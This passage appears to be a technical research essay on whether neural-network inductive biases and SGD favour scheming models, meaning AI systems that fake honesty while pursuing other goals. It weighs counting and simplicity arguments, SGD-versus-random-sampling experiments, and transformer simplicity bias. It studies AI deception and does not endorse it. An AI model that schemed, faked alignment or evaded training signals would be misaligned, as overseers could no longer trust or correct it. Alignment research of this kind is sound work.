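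The same result holds with more exceptions. About 1.8 × 10^18 functions differ from f on exactly 32 unseen inputs, but naming the 32 takes 60.7 bits, so their combined probability is again 2^(−c) times that of f, where c is whatever overhead they need in bits. The calculation assumes that "f with exceptions" is the shortest description of each wrong function. Some will have shorter descriptions, which would increase the total.

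If the probability instead falls as 2^(−aK), a class of 2^n functions that each need n + c extra bits has

2^n × 2^(−a(n+c)) = 2^((1−a)n − ac)

times the probability of f. The table gives this ratio for an invented overhead of 4 bits.

| a | 64 functions with one exception | 1.8 × 10^18 functions with 32 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 340 million |
| 0.9 | 1/8 | about 5.5 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
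| 1.1 | 1/32 | about 1/1,400 |

When a is below 1, a large class does better than a small one with the same overhead, and something like the counting argument still holds. The large class does worse when a is above 1.

For goals, n is the number of bits needed to pick out one scheming goal from the others. The overhead c is what every schemer has to specify minus what the honest model has to specify, which can be negative. If a is 1, it makes no difference whether there are a thousand possible scheming goals or 10^30. Pope's llama example implies that c is positive, since a schemer needs extra machinery. Hubinger's complexity sum implies that c is negative, because a schemer can leave its goal unspecified and an honest model can't. Byrnes's claim that counting and simplicity are the same argument also holds only if a is 1, since otherwise the two give different odds.

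We can calculate c exactly in one very simple case, the seven-input perceptron that Mingard and colleagues studied. Before training, "always 0" has probability 1/128, and the functions that differ from it on exactly one input also have a combined probability of 1/128, so c is zero. No one has done a comparable calculation for goals, so neither Hubinger nor his critics know what c is, or even whether it is positive.

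### The overhead depends on the language

Description length doesn't determine c, because c depends on the programming language. A language with a short command for exceptions gives a smaller c than one without. Carlsmith writes that he isn't sure when such differences matter for arguments about schemers. They matter a great deal in the calculation above, because everything else cancels.

One way to avoid choosing a language arbitrarily is to find the one that a network's own weights express. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) does this for a small two-layer network. Each setting of the weights corresponds to a logical formula in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of conditions joined by "or", such as "(first digit and not second digit) or third digit". Each hidden neuron represents one condition. Its weight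 for a digit is 1 if the digit must be 1, −1 if it must be 0, and 0 if it doesn't matter. A final switch can reverse all the outputs. The complexity of a function is the number of digits its shortest formula mentions, counting repeats. This equals the smallest number of non-zero weights that the first layer needs.

In this language, "return the first digit" has length 1. Adding one exception means mentioning the other six digits, which raises the length to 7. Parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of digits are 1, takes one line of Python, but its formula has to list all 64 inputs that give 1, with seven digits each, for a length of 448. Changing one of those outputs to 0 reduces the length to 441, which makes the wrong function simpler than the intended one. In Python, the same change would make the program longer, so even the sign of the difference depends on the language.

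The thesis reports that when Mingard and his co-authors sampled these networks 100 million times with four inputs, they found all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Functions with short formulas were generally much more common, but parity functions were far rarer than other functions with formulas of similar length. So even in a network built to match these formulas, length doesn't determine probability, and no single value of a fits every kind of function.

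They also trained seven-input versions, using random search instead of SGD. The networks eventually learned the parity of up to four digits but never did better than chance on six or seven, and with seven, more training data made them worse. Adding weight decay, which penalizes large weights, helped a lot when a short formula existed. With weight decay and 64 training examples, the network learned four-digit parity perfectly and found its shortest formula, which has eight conditions.

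This suggests that *a* isn't a fixed property of neural networks. In the tanh experiments, a wider spread of initial weights lowered *a*, and weight decay strengthens the preference for short formulas in these small networks. An estimate of the odds of scheming that relied on *a* would therefore also depend on the developers' settings.

### Do networks follow description length at all?

The best theoretical support for using Kolmogorov complexity comes from Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. Musat studies looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and can use as much memory as they need, so they can run any program. Their weights have limited precision. For these networks, Musat proves that

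smallest total weight ~ K(f) / log2 K(f)

Total weight is, in effect, the number of non-zero weights a network needs to compute f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as f becomes more complex. The proof turns such a network into a program by listing its non-zero weights and their positions, with each position taking roughly log2 K bits. It also turns a program into a network by storing the program in the pattern of which weights are non-zero and letting the loop run it. Taken at face value, the formula implies that a function with a million-bit program needs about 50,000 non-zero weights.

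Because weight decay pushes networks towards small weights, the theorem gives some reason to think that training favours short programs. But it covers only the best possible network, which SGD may not find. It also doesn't determine c. A theorem about ratios can't distinguish two functions whose programs are a million bits long and differ in length by 50 bits, but those 50 bits might determine the odds between them.

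The result also doesn't carry over easily to random weights, the subject of the network prior. Musat considers ever larger networks with independently drawn random weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost none of the networks ever output anything. Musat calls these partial results and leaves open whether the first kind of distribution could still favour short programs. For now, the theorem supports Hubinger's view of what weight decay favours more than his view of what random networks compute.

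Belrose argues that Kolmogorov complexity is the wrong framework for neural networks because a network has a fixed size and running time. This is a good objection for networks that run once and stop, which Musat's theorem doesn't cover. It is weaker for language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, since they apply the same weights repeatedly to a growing text. Musat cites proofs that this lets them run any program in principle. But the number of weights is still fixed, so an argument about programs of unlimited size may be misleading.

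Hubinger conceded to Belrose that Kolmogorov complexity captures some important facts about how networks generalize but is badly wrong in other ways. He said he uses it because it is simple to reason about. Chris Mingard also agreed in a forum discussion that it isn't the best measure for the random-network results. He said that he and his colleagues refer to it because of the theoretical bound, which works quite well with several different measures.

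A commenter in the same discussion calculated exact probabilities for a perceptron with two inputs, drawing its two weights and threshold uniformly from a range centred on zero. The function "both inputs are 1" had probability 1/48 and "at least one input is 1" had probability 1/24. In most programming languages these are equally short ("and" and "or"), but the second is twice as likely, a difference of one bit. That difference is unimportant for explaining why networks generalize, where the gaps run to hundreds of bits. It matters more when comparing goals, where the whole difference might be a few dozen bits.

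### Fifty parameters or fifty bits

Carlsmith has tried to estimate how much simpler a schemer's goal could be, starting from the number of parameters needed to store a concept. GPT-4 has roughly a trillion parameters. If at most 1 per cent of them represent concepts as complex as "honesty", and it represents at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about a million parameters. Leaving honesty out of the goal would then save no more than a millionth of the model's parameters.

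Even that overstates the schemer's advantage, because a schemer has to understand honesty in order to fake it. The comparison should count only the extra machinery needed to turn a concept the model already has into its goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but it isn't obvious that someone who understands both would need more machinery to pursue *wabi-sabi* than to pursue pleasure.

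He then imagines that the model has 2^50 concepts that could become goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept a different address, so the average address needs to be no longer than that. If the simplest honest goal has an address of about average length, and each bit requires one parameter, then pointing to the honest goal takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest scheming goal. That is one twenty-billionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. He thinks differences of this kind are plausibly "very small indeed", though he expects a careful version of the argument to be tricky.

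But a preference for simplicity can also work through probabilities. If each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its prior probability, a 50-bit difference gives odds of 2^50 to 1, or about 10^15 to 1, in favour of the scheming goal, even though 50 bits is a negligible share of the model.

Which of these matters depends on which of Carlsmith's two accounts of simplicity is right. If simple goals help only by freeing parameters, freeing 50 out of a trillion will make almost no difference. If training picks among equally good models in proportion to their prior probability, 50 bits matter as much in a model with a trillion parameters as in one with a thousand.

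The answer also depends on the number of bits needed to specify each parameter. Requiring a weight to be positive takes one bit if positive and negative values are equally likely. Requiring it to fall in a range with a prior probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. In Musat's looped networks, a non-zero weight can carry about 40 bits when the whole program is a trillion bits long, so 50 bits would fit into one or two weights, even though 50 bits corresponds to odds of about 10^15 to 1. We therefore can't tell from the number of parameters alone whether the prior probability is small.

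The figure of 10^15 is doubtful because it assumes that all 2^50 concepts have addresses of the same length. This treats them as equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again. Training may make some concepts much easier to use as goals than others. Carlsmith points out that if concepts prominent in training are simpler to pursue, this should help honest goals too, since training is full of references to the intended task. If the intended goal had a 12-bit address and the simplest scheming goal had a 5-bit address, the odds would be 128 to 1 in favor of the scheming goal.

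Carlsmith also points out that if SGD selects very hard for simple goals and the course of training doesn't matter, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, because that happens to be the simplest long-term goal available. He doubts this odd prediction, partly because he doubts that the course of training can be ignored.

The odds of 10^15 to 1 (about 50 bits) in favor of schemers matter only if schemers and honest models perform almost equally well. In the calculation that Mingard and colleagues use to combine the prior with the data, a function that is wrong on a fraction ε of cases has probability (1 − ε)^m of getting m random training examples right. For a million examples, this falls to 2^(−50) when ε is about 1 in 29,000. A schemer that made mistakes that often, when an honest model made none, would lose its whole advantage. The schemer's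 extra reasoning might cause that many errors without anyone noticing. The odds also matter only if SGD selects between the two kinds of model roughly as a random draw from the network prior would.

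## Whether gradient descent picks functions by their share of parameter space

The odds that the network prior gives to honest and scheming models matter only if training roughly preserves them. Large networks are trained with SGD, which starts from one random point and moves towards lower error. It could therefore end at functions that we would almost never get by drawing random weights until one set fit the data. The study that Hubinger cites as evidence for his second picture compares the two procedures.

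### Two ways to get a perfect fit

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define two probabilities for a function f and a training set S. The first, P_SGD(f|S), is the probability that a network computes f after SGD has trained it from random starting weights to zero error on S. The second applies to any f that fits S:

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the training data. P_B is therefore the distribution over functions that results from drawing weights from the initialization distribution and discarding every network that makes a training error. P(S) is the same for every f, so if P_SGD matches P_B, SGD preserves the prior's relative odds among the functions that fit.

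The main experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, labelled odd or even. The team defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 other digits, which leaves 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, functions that fit the training set. They trained a million networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and stopped each one after its first error-free pass through the data. Then they counted how often each function came up and compared these frequencies with a million samples from an approximation to P_B.

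The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability in both the SGD runs and the random samples. Each function's probabilities in the two samples usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only about 10^-30. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the random samples. The random samples had a slightly lower average test error, at 1.61 per cent against 1.88 per cent for the SGD runs.

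The team found similar correlations for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), for a network that reads film reviews, and for a set of only 301 ionosphere measurements. The correlations also held for four variants of SGD. Training settings had a smaller effect. With the Adam optimizer, for example, raising the number of examples per step from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent.

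Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement by the size of each function's region of parameter space. If one region is larger than another by many orders of magnitude, SGD is more likely to start near it and reach it, whatever route it takes. This argument requires very large differences in size. When the team gave 20 per cent of the training digits random labels, the prior was less concentrated on a handful of functions, and the match became much worse. Functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3 per cent of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3 per cent under SGD. SGD's average error was 13.4 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for random sampling.

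Agreement to within a factor of ten is impressive when probabilities range over 30 orders of magnitude, but it may not be close enough for an argument about schemers. If SGD raised or lowered the odds of scheming by a factor of ten, Carlsmith's estimate of 25 per cent would become 77 or 3 per cent.

### The Gaussian-process approximation

The random samples in this comparison came from a Gaussian process rather than real networks, because nobody could draw random weights until a network happened to classify 10,000 digits correctly. Each neuron adds up many small random contributions, and the sum approaches a bell curve as the number of contributions grows. In an infinitely wide network, the outputs for any set of images follow a joint bell curve, with correlations that depend only on the architecture, the spread of the initial weights and the images. The team could then fix the outputs on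 the training images and use algebra to calculate the distribution of outputs on the test images.

This method treats the labels as numerical targets, 1 and −1, which is slightly different from requiring the output for every training image to be on the right side of zero. The team needed a second approximation for cross-entropy, the more usual measure of error in classification, and they suspect it made the match looser in those experiments.

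Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to stay close to the infinite-width limit, but they cite Wenzel and colleagues, who found larger differences between SGD and random sampling when they approximated finite-width networks.

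A bad approximation would be unlikely to match a million trained networks function by function, so the agreement is probably real for the networks in the study. But very wide networks may be a special case. In a simplified theory of infinitely wide networks, the output depends linearly on the weights, and Mingard and colleagues note that gradient descent provably samples from P_B in that setting. A large language model changes its internal features a great deal during training, which the linear theory leaves out.

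### Guessing weights until they fit

The approximation is unnecessary on a problem so small that random guessing sometimes succeeds. Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used guess-and-check, which draws weights uniformly at random until a network gets every training example right. Test accuracy was comparable to SGD's. Their conference slides show guess-and-check on 16 MNIST digits from two classes, and other gradient-free methods on 100 to 1,000 examples. Those other methods improve a network step by step, so they test whether gradients are necessary rather than whether random sampling is enough.

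The result became the main evidence for the volume hypothesis, which says that trained networks generalize well mainly because well-generalizing solutions fill more of the low-error part of parameter space than poorly generalizing ones. On this view, any bias of SGD itself toward well-generalizing solutions is secondary.

Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD classified 83.6 per cent of new images correctly and guess-and-check 82.8 per cent. When they used the standard method, which scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent and guess-and-check's barely changed.

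The reason is that large starting weights produce large outputs. As soon as such a network classifies every training example correctly, its loss is close to zero, so SGD makes almost no further changes. This leaves the boundary between the two classes close to some of the training images. Random guessing doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change how these networks classify anything.

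Here SGD's accuracy changed by almost 13 points even though the network prior stayed the same. Unlike in the tanh experiments, the change can only have come from the course of training.

Peleg and Hein also criticize how Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths. Chiang and colleagues grouped networks by a loss adjusted for the size of the weights, and within a group, wider guess-and-check networks did better. Peleg and Hein argue that this adjustment means different things at different widths. When they instead adjusted for how fast a network's output changes as its input changes, wider guess-and-check networks did worse within a group. As width increased, test accuracy, which needs no adjustment, stayed about the same for guess-and-check but improved for SGD. Adding depth made guess-and-check worse and usually didn't help SGD.

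They also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check that already fitted the data perfectly, and SGD improved nearly all of them. So with this little data, the best solutions occupy a small part of the parameter space that fits the data, but SGD still moves into that part.

Peleg and Hein's comparison is limited to at most 32 training examples because the number of attempts that guessing requires grows exponentially with the number of examples. A function that gives random yes-or-no answers fits 32 examples about once in 4 billion attempts.

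A group of physicists used a different method to study larger training sets. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) estimated the volume of parameter space at each level of training and test error for a small network separating points on a spiral. Most of the volume with very low training error also had very high test accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this to four tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*. According to the 2026 journal version, the networks typical of the largest volume generally did better than networks trained by SGD, especially when the networks were narrow.

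This supports the volume hypothesis but not the claim that SGD samples by volume. If SGD sampled by volume, its networks would generalize about as well as typical ones, but here they generalized worse. Solutions that generalize well can fill most of the space even if SGD ends up in an unusual part of it. The argument about schemers requires that SGD sample by volume.

### Counting networks with binary weights

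Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that these conflicting results came from different amounts of data. They tested this on networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1. A network with N weights then has 2^N possible settings, so volume can be measured by counting settings.

The smallest network had 75,958 weights in one convolutional layer and two fully connected ones. A deeper version with a second convolutional layer had 76,282 weights, and a wider version with twice as large a hidden fully connected layer had 151,862. All three learned to sort images into ten classes from 30, 300 or 600 MNIST or Fashion-MNIST examples, with equal numbers from each class.

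Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that get A training examples and Q test examples right. Nobody can list all 2^75,958 settings, so the team estimated g with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from physics for counting states when some kinds are vastly more common than others.

1. Start with the same estimate of g for every combination of A and Q.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and measure the new accuracies.
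3. Keep the change with probability min(1, g(old)/g(new)), which makes moves to common combinations less likely.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor, at first about 2.7, so that the walk is less likely to return there.
5. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and continue.

When the factor is very close to 1 and the visits are still even, the estimates are nearly proportional to the true counts. Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks at once, each covering its own range of accuracies, and let walks with overlapping ranges exchange networks. They included only networks with at most five training errors. The longest run took 645 hours.

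Among the settings with no training errors, the number at each test accuracy falls off steeply on both sides of a peak, so a random draw would almost certainly land near it. The "random" columns below give the test accuracy at that peak. Gradient descent (GD) uses the whole training set at every step, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small batch. All figures are percentages, and the GD and SGD figures are averages.

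| Training examples | Network | MNIST: random | GD | SGD | Fashion-MNIST: random | GD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
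| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

SGD beats a random draw by 17 to 27 points with 30 examples and by 7 to 12 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's own bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

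SGD stays ahead throughout, but its lead clearly shrinks from 30 to 300 examples. The trend is much less clear after that. The lead grew slightly between 300 and 600 in three of the six comparisons, although this could be noise, since the SGD averages vary by several points.

Whether the gap narrows with more data also depends on how it is measured. With 30 MNIST examples, random draws made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they made 1.9 to 2.2 times as many, so gradient descent's advantage grew by that measure. On Fashion-MNIST, its advantage shrank in both accuracy and error ratio. The peak also becomes sharper with more data, so networks a few points better than typical make up a smaller share of the space. A smaller gap in accuracy therefore doesn't show that SGD has come closer to sampling by volume.

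The amount of data may not fully explain the earlier disagreement either. Yang and colleagues found that typical networks generally did better than SGD, but Pakman and colleagues found that SGD still did better than a random draw with 600 examples. The two teams used different kinds of weights, networks and training, and any of these could matter. Pakman and colleagues say they wanted to isolate basic geometric effects, not to model large-scale training.

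### Why more data helps a random draw

A short calculation, close to one that Pakman and colleagues outline, shows why random draws improve with data. Suppose the intended function has prior probability p. By the formula in the previous section, a function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases fits m random training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so on average such functions make up at most

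(1 − ε)^m / p

of the networks that fit. If p is 2^(−100) and ε is 10 per cent, about 700 examples bring this down to roughly 1 per cent. With 600 examples the formula gives a number above 1, which is no limit at all. A random draw can thus go from having no guarantee to being quite reliable over a fairly small range of training-set sizes, and the size required depends on how probable the intended function was to begin with.

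In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a related result for ReLU networks with continuous weights. They draw weights uniformly, within fixed limits, from all settings that fit the data. If a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, a larger network of width W and depth D drawn this way has an error of at most about wdWD/n after n examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The small network can sit inside the large one in a huge number of ways, because many of the spare weights can vary without changing the output much. With w = 5, d = 2, W = 100 and D = 5, wdWD is 5,000, while the large network has about 50,000 weights.

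The theorem shows that good generalization doesn't require anything special from SGD if there is enough data and a compact explanation exists, but it doesn't describe what SGD actually does.

Pakman and colleagues also criticize the volume hypothesis as an explanation, because whether a network "generalizes well" depends on the cases it sees after training as well as on the training set. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, which can be defined without knowing those later cases, and to treat the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of it.

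The criticism is especially relevant to goals. In the coin game that Langosco and colleagues studied, a system that always moves right generalizes perfectly if the coin stays at the right-hand end and badly if someone moves it. The training games are the same in both cases, and so is the volume of parameter space filled by networks that always move right. The claim that good solutions fill more space therefore doesn't help until someone specifies which cases a solution is judged on.

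### Do different runs reach the same result?

Hubinger considered evidence about path dependence, the degree to which the final model depends on the course of training and not only on the data and the prior. As evidence for high path dependence, he cited an experiment in which researchers further trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies all scored about 84 per cent on ordinary test questions. But when the researchers tested them on whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", which it doesn't, scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

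The BERT result shows that training on the same data can produce quite different behaviour on unfamiliar cases, even when ordinary test scores are nearly identical. It doesn't show that SGD departs from random sampling, because random draws would also split evenly between two rules if each held half the volume that fits the data. To test whether SGD does depart from it, someone would have to compare each rule's frequency among the trained copies with its share of the volume, as Mingard and colleagues did for digits. The copies also began from the same pretrained weights, so the relevant starting distribution wasn't the one developers use for an untrained network.

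Hubinger's other example was reinforcement learning, where runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different performance. This seems to be stronger evidence for path dependence, because a system trained by reinforcement learning helps produce its own training data. A player that never tries the left side of a game level gets no examples from there. P_B(f|S) assumes a fixed training set S, but in reinforcement learning S depends on what the system did earlier.

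On the other side, Hubinger cited grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly starts to get new examples right. He took this as a sign that training eventually reaches the simple, general solution even after a bad start.

Later work supports part of this. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the memorizing network to a liquid that cools so quickly that it becomes glass instead of a crystal. Standard training reduces the error too quickly and traps the network in a solution that doesn't generalize, although generalizing solutions take up much more volume in parameter space. A training method based on Wang-Landau sampling removed the delay before generalization. On this account, volume predicts which solution a network eventually reaches but not which one it has when it first fits the data, so the result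 depends on when developers stop training.

Even a network that has grokked may not be typical. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), researchers took networks that had learned modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and made them memorize new, noisy examples. Networks sampled by volume kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a common variant of SGD, fell to about 75 per cent. Both kinds had performed equally well until then, so matching test scores aren't enough to show that training has sampled by volume.

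### What each answer would mean for goals

If SGD did sample by volume, the relative odds of an honest model and a schemer that both fit the data would be the ratio of their prior probabilities. The overhead c from the previous section, the extra bits that a schemer has to specify, would largely determine those odds. To make schemers less likely, developers would have to change the architecture, the initialization distribution or the data themselves, because reordering the same data wouldn't help. Repeated training runs would produce schemers at a steady rate, which might be close to zero or one.

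If SGD has consistent biases of its own, the prior would need to be corrected for them. Peleg and Hein found one such bias, toward wide margins (decision boundaries far from the training examples), and it helped a lot with recognizing digits. It isn't obvious whether an honest model or a schemer would have the wider margin.

If training is strongly path dependent, the prior over finished models would matter less than the goals a model happened to have when it became able to scheme. Developers would then have a chance to shape those goals early, but Hubinger expects schemers in this case too.

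Large models train on trillions of words, but the amount of data that helps determine their goals may be much smaller. A model with the goal of helping and a model with a different goal would behave the same on most of those words, so only the few examples on which their behaviour differs can distinguish the two goals. Choosing between goals may therefore be more like the experiments with 30 examples, where SGD and random sampling disagreed most, than those with plenty of data. Nobody has tested this inference. The resemblance is also imperfect, because a large model has learned a great deal from the rest of its data by the time the few decisive examples matter, while the small networks were trained only on their 30 examples.

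The small-data experiments also don't show which way SGD would depart from the prior. SGD did better than random draws on digits and clothes, but in the coin game, ordinary training without any decisive examples led to the wrong goal.

No training example distinguishes an honest model from a schemer that never makes an error in training. The formula (1 − ε)^m / p can't rule out such a schemer, because ε measures errors on the kind of cases that appear in training, and the schemer makes none. Training on another trillion words of the same kind would not change the schemer's odds against an honest model, which would still depend on the prior or the path of training.

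## Whether results on seven-bit inputs carry over to large language models

The networks in the Boolean experiments differ from a large language model in nearly every way that could affect the network prior.

| | Boolean experiments | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | 128 | Any text up to a maximum length |
| Architecture | Fully connected layers | Transformers |
| Output | One binary digit | A sequence, built one token at a time |
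| Training data | Often half of all possible inputs | Trillions of words, a negligible share of all possible texts |
| Start of the last stage of training | Random weights | Weights from earlier training |

With 128 inputs, a string of 128 outputs describes the whole function. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are around 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Nobody can write out a function on that many inputs, so researchers compare models on a sample. Two models that agree on the sample may differ elsewhere. This is a serious problem with schemers, because an ordinary sample is unlikely to contain the situations in which a schemer would act differently from an honest model.

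### What the layers are made of

The effect of architecture is easier to test. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random networks two continuous inputs instead of seven binary ones. They evaluated each network on a regular grid of points, which turns its function into a greyscale picture. They measured the picture's complexity by the frequency of the waves that make it up, the order of the polynomials that fit it, and its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The three measures agreed closely. This partly answers the objection that tables of outputs ignore which inputs are close together, because the wave and polynomial measures take closeness into account.

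Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size, which fits what Mingard and colleagues found for tanh. The paper also describes a network built from fixed sine waves that has no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, it computes functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but the paper calls it "practically useless" because it has no bias towards any level of complexity.

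Simplicity bias comes from particular components, and a transformer combines some that lower complexity with others that raise it. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels measured. Layer normalization, which rescales the values inside each layer, stopped large weights from raising complexity. Multiplying internal values together, as a transformer's attention layers do, raised complexity even in ReLU networks.

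Teney and colleagues found that these differences persist after training. In one task, a network had to add whole numbers modulo 10, 7 or 4 and say whether the result fell in the lower part of the range. The answer changes more often when the modulus is smaller. A ReLU network solved only the modulo 10 version. It could fit the training examples perfectly in the other two, but it failed on new ones. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions after the team tuned a multiplier that controls their bias toward simple or complex functions.

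Another of their experiments is closer to the question of goals. The team trained networks on pictures of digits next to a coloured band. The brightness of the colour and the value of the digit both predicted the label, so a network could do well in training by using either. Networks with a strong preference for simplicity relied on the colour, and those with an intermediate preference were best at using the digit. Changing the multiplier was therefore enough to change which rule a network learned from the same data. If goals behave similarly, the choice between two goals that fit the training data could depend on engineering details that nobody chose with goals in mind.

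### Where the usual bias hurts

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for the best bias for each task instead of comparing existing ones. They made the activation function learnable, representing it as a chain of about 50 straight segments. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation, and an outer loop adjusted the activation to improve accuracy on examples held back from training. Each round of the outer loop started with new random weights, so that the activation would work for more than one network.

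On image classification, the search for activation functions gained little over ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a smooth variant that many transformers use. When networks were trained on the same images to output the digit as a number rather than choose among ten classes, the learned activations clearly beat ReLU, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. The learned activations also removed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees across 16 tabular datasets, and they could eliminate the delay in grokking.

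Changing only the form of the answer changed which bias worked best, so it is risky to assume that the bias that suits image classifiers also governs how a language model acquires goals. Teney and colleagues also found networks with the same measured complexity but different accuracy. Even an exact measurement of simplicity bias would therefore not fully describe a network's biases.

### Sequences from untrained transformers

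In the 2024 study, Teney and colleagues also tested random transformers. For each of 1,000 sequences, they drew new random weights for GPT-2, started with one random token and generated 100 more, always choosing the token with the highest score. The sequences were relatively compressible, as Goldblum and colleagues had found earlier. Replacing GPT-2's usual GELU activation with ReLU made them simpler, and tanh or sine made them more complex, much as in the plain networks.

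This experiment is the most direct evidence that a simplicity bias extends to transformers with random weights, but it does not measure P(f). The Boolean experiments recorded a network's answer to every input, whereas this one recorded a single continuation of a single token. Each new token becomes part of the next input, so a network that responds similarly to similar inputs can easily start repeating itself. A repetitive sequence may show little more than this tendency, and it doesn't show how a random transformer's answers vary across prompts.

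### Transformers on parity tasks

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, October 2026) compares small trained transformers with plain fully connected networks on noisy parity. The input is a string of d binary digits, about half of which matter, and the label indicates whether an odd number of those digits are 1. In some experiments, a fixed share of the labels is wrong. The network must learn which digits matter, which gets harder as d grows.

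Both kinds of network learned the parity rule for 16 digits from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. By contrast, the small logical-formula networks that Mingard and colleagues trained by random search never did better than chance on the parity of six or seven digits. Whether parity is learnable in practice can thus depend on the combination of network, training method and data.

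When some labels were wrong, the transformers tended to learn the parity rule, while the plain networks more often memorized the errors. The transformers did worse on long, complicated rules, even when those rules predicted the label perfectly. Paren interprets both results as signs that transformers have the stronger simplicity bias, which agrees with earlier work by Peters and colleagues.

The comparison doesn't isolate architecture. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters. Unlike the plain network, it was also trained with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Weight decay strengthened the preference for short formulas in Mingard's networks, so it may account for some of the difference. The results also combine the network prior with the effects of the optimizer, because these are trained networks.

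More data sometimes made the transformer worse. With 10,000 training steps and 80,000 examples of an 18-digit rule, it got 50.6 per cent of the training examples right, barely better than guessing. With 100,000 steps on the same number of examples, it learned the rule perfectly, so the first run had stopped too early. If a model's goals depend on rules it learns slowly, the length of training could matter as much as the prior.

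### When data outweigh the prior

In the Boolean experiments, the training data often covered half of all inputs, and the prior determined the outputs for the rest. A language model is trained on a tiny share of possible texts but a very large number of examples. The earlier calculation with a million examples showed that a small difference in error rates can cancel a 50-bit advantage in the prior. With a trillion tokens, an average difference in loss of 3.5 × 10^(−11) nats per token would cancel the same advantage (a nat is about 1.44 bits), if training combined the prior and the data exactly by Bayes' rule.

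A modest preference in the prior therefore matters mainly when two models predict the training text equally well. The small networks are evidence about that case only if their bias resembles a large model's on inputs for which training doesn't determine the output. The evidence on architecture gives reason to doubt that it does.

### The chance of drawing a language model

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI tried to measure the prior of networks far too large for brute-force sampling. They asked how likely a random draw of weights is to behave almost exactly like a particular trained network.

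They call the trained network the anchor and write its weights as θ. The difference in behaviour between the anchor and a network with weights θ′ is

C(θ′) = E_x[ D_KL( f(x; θ) ‖ f(x; θ′) ) ]

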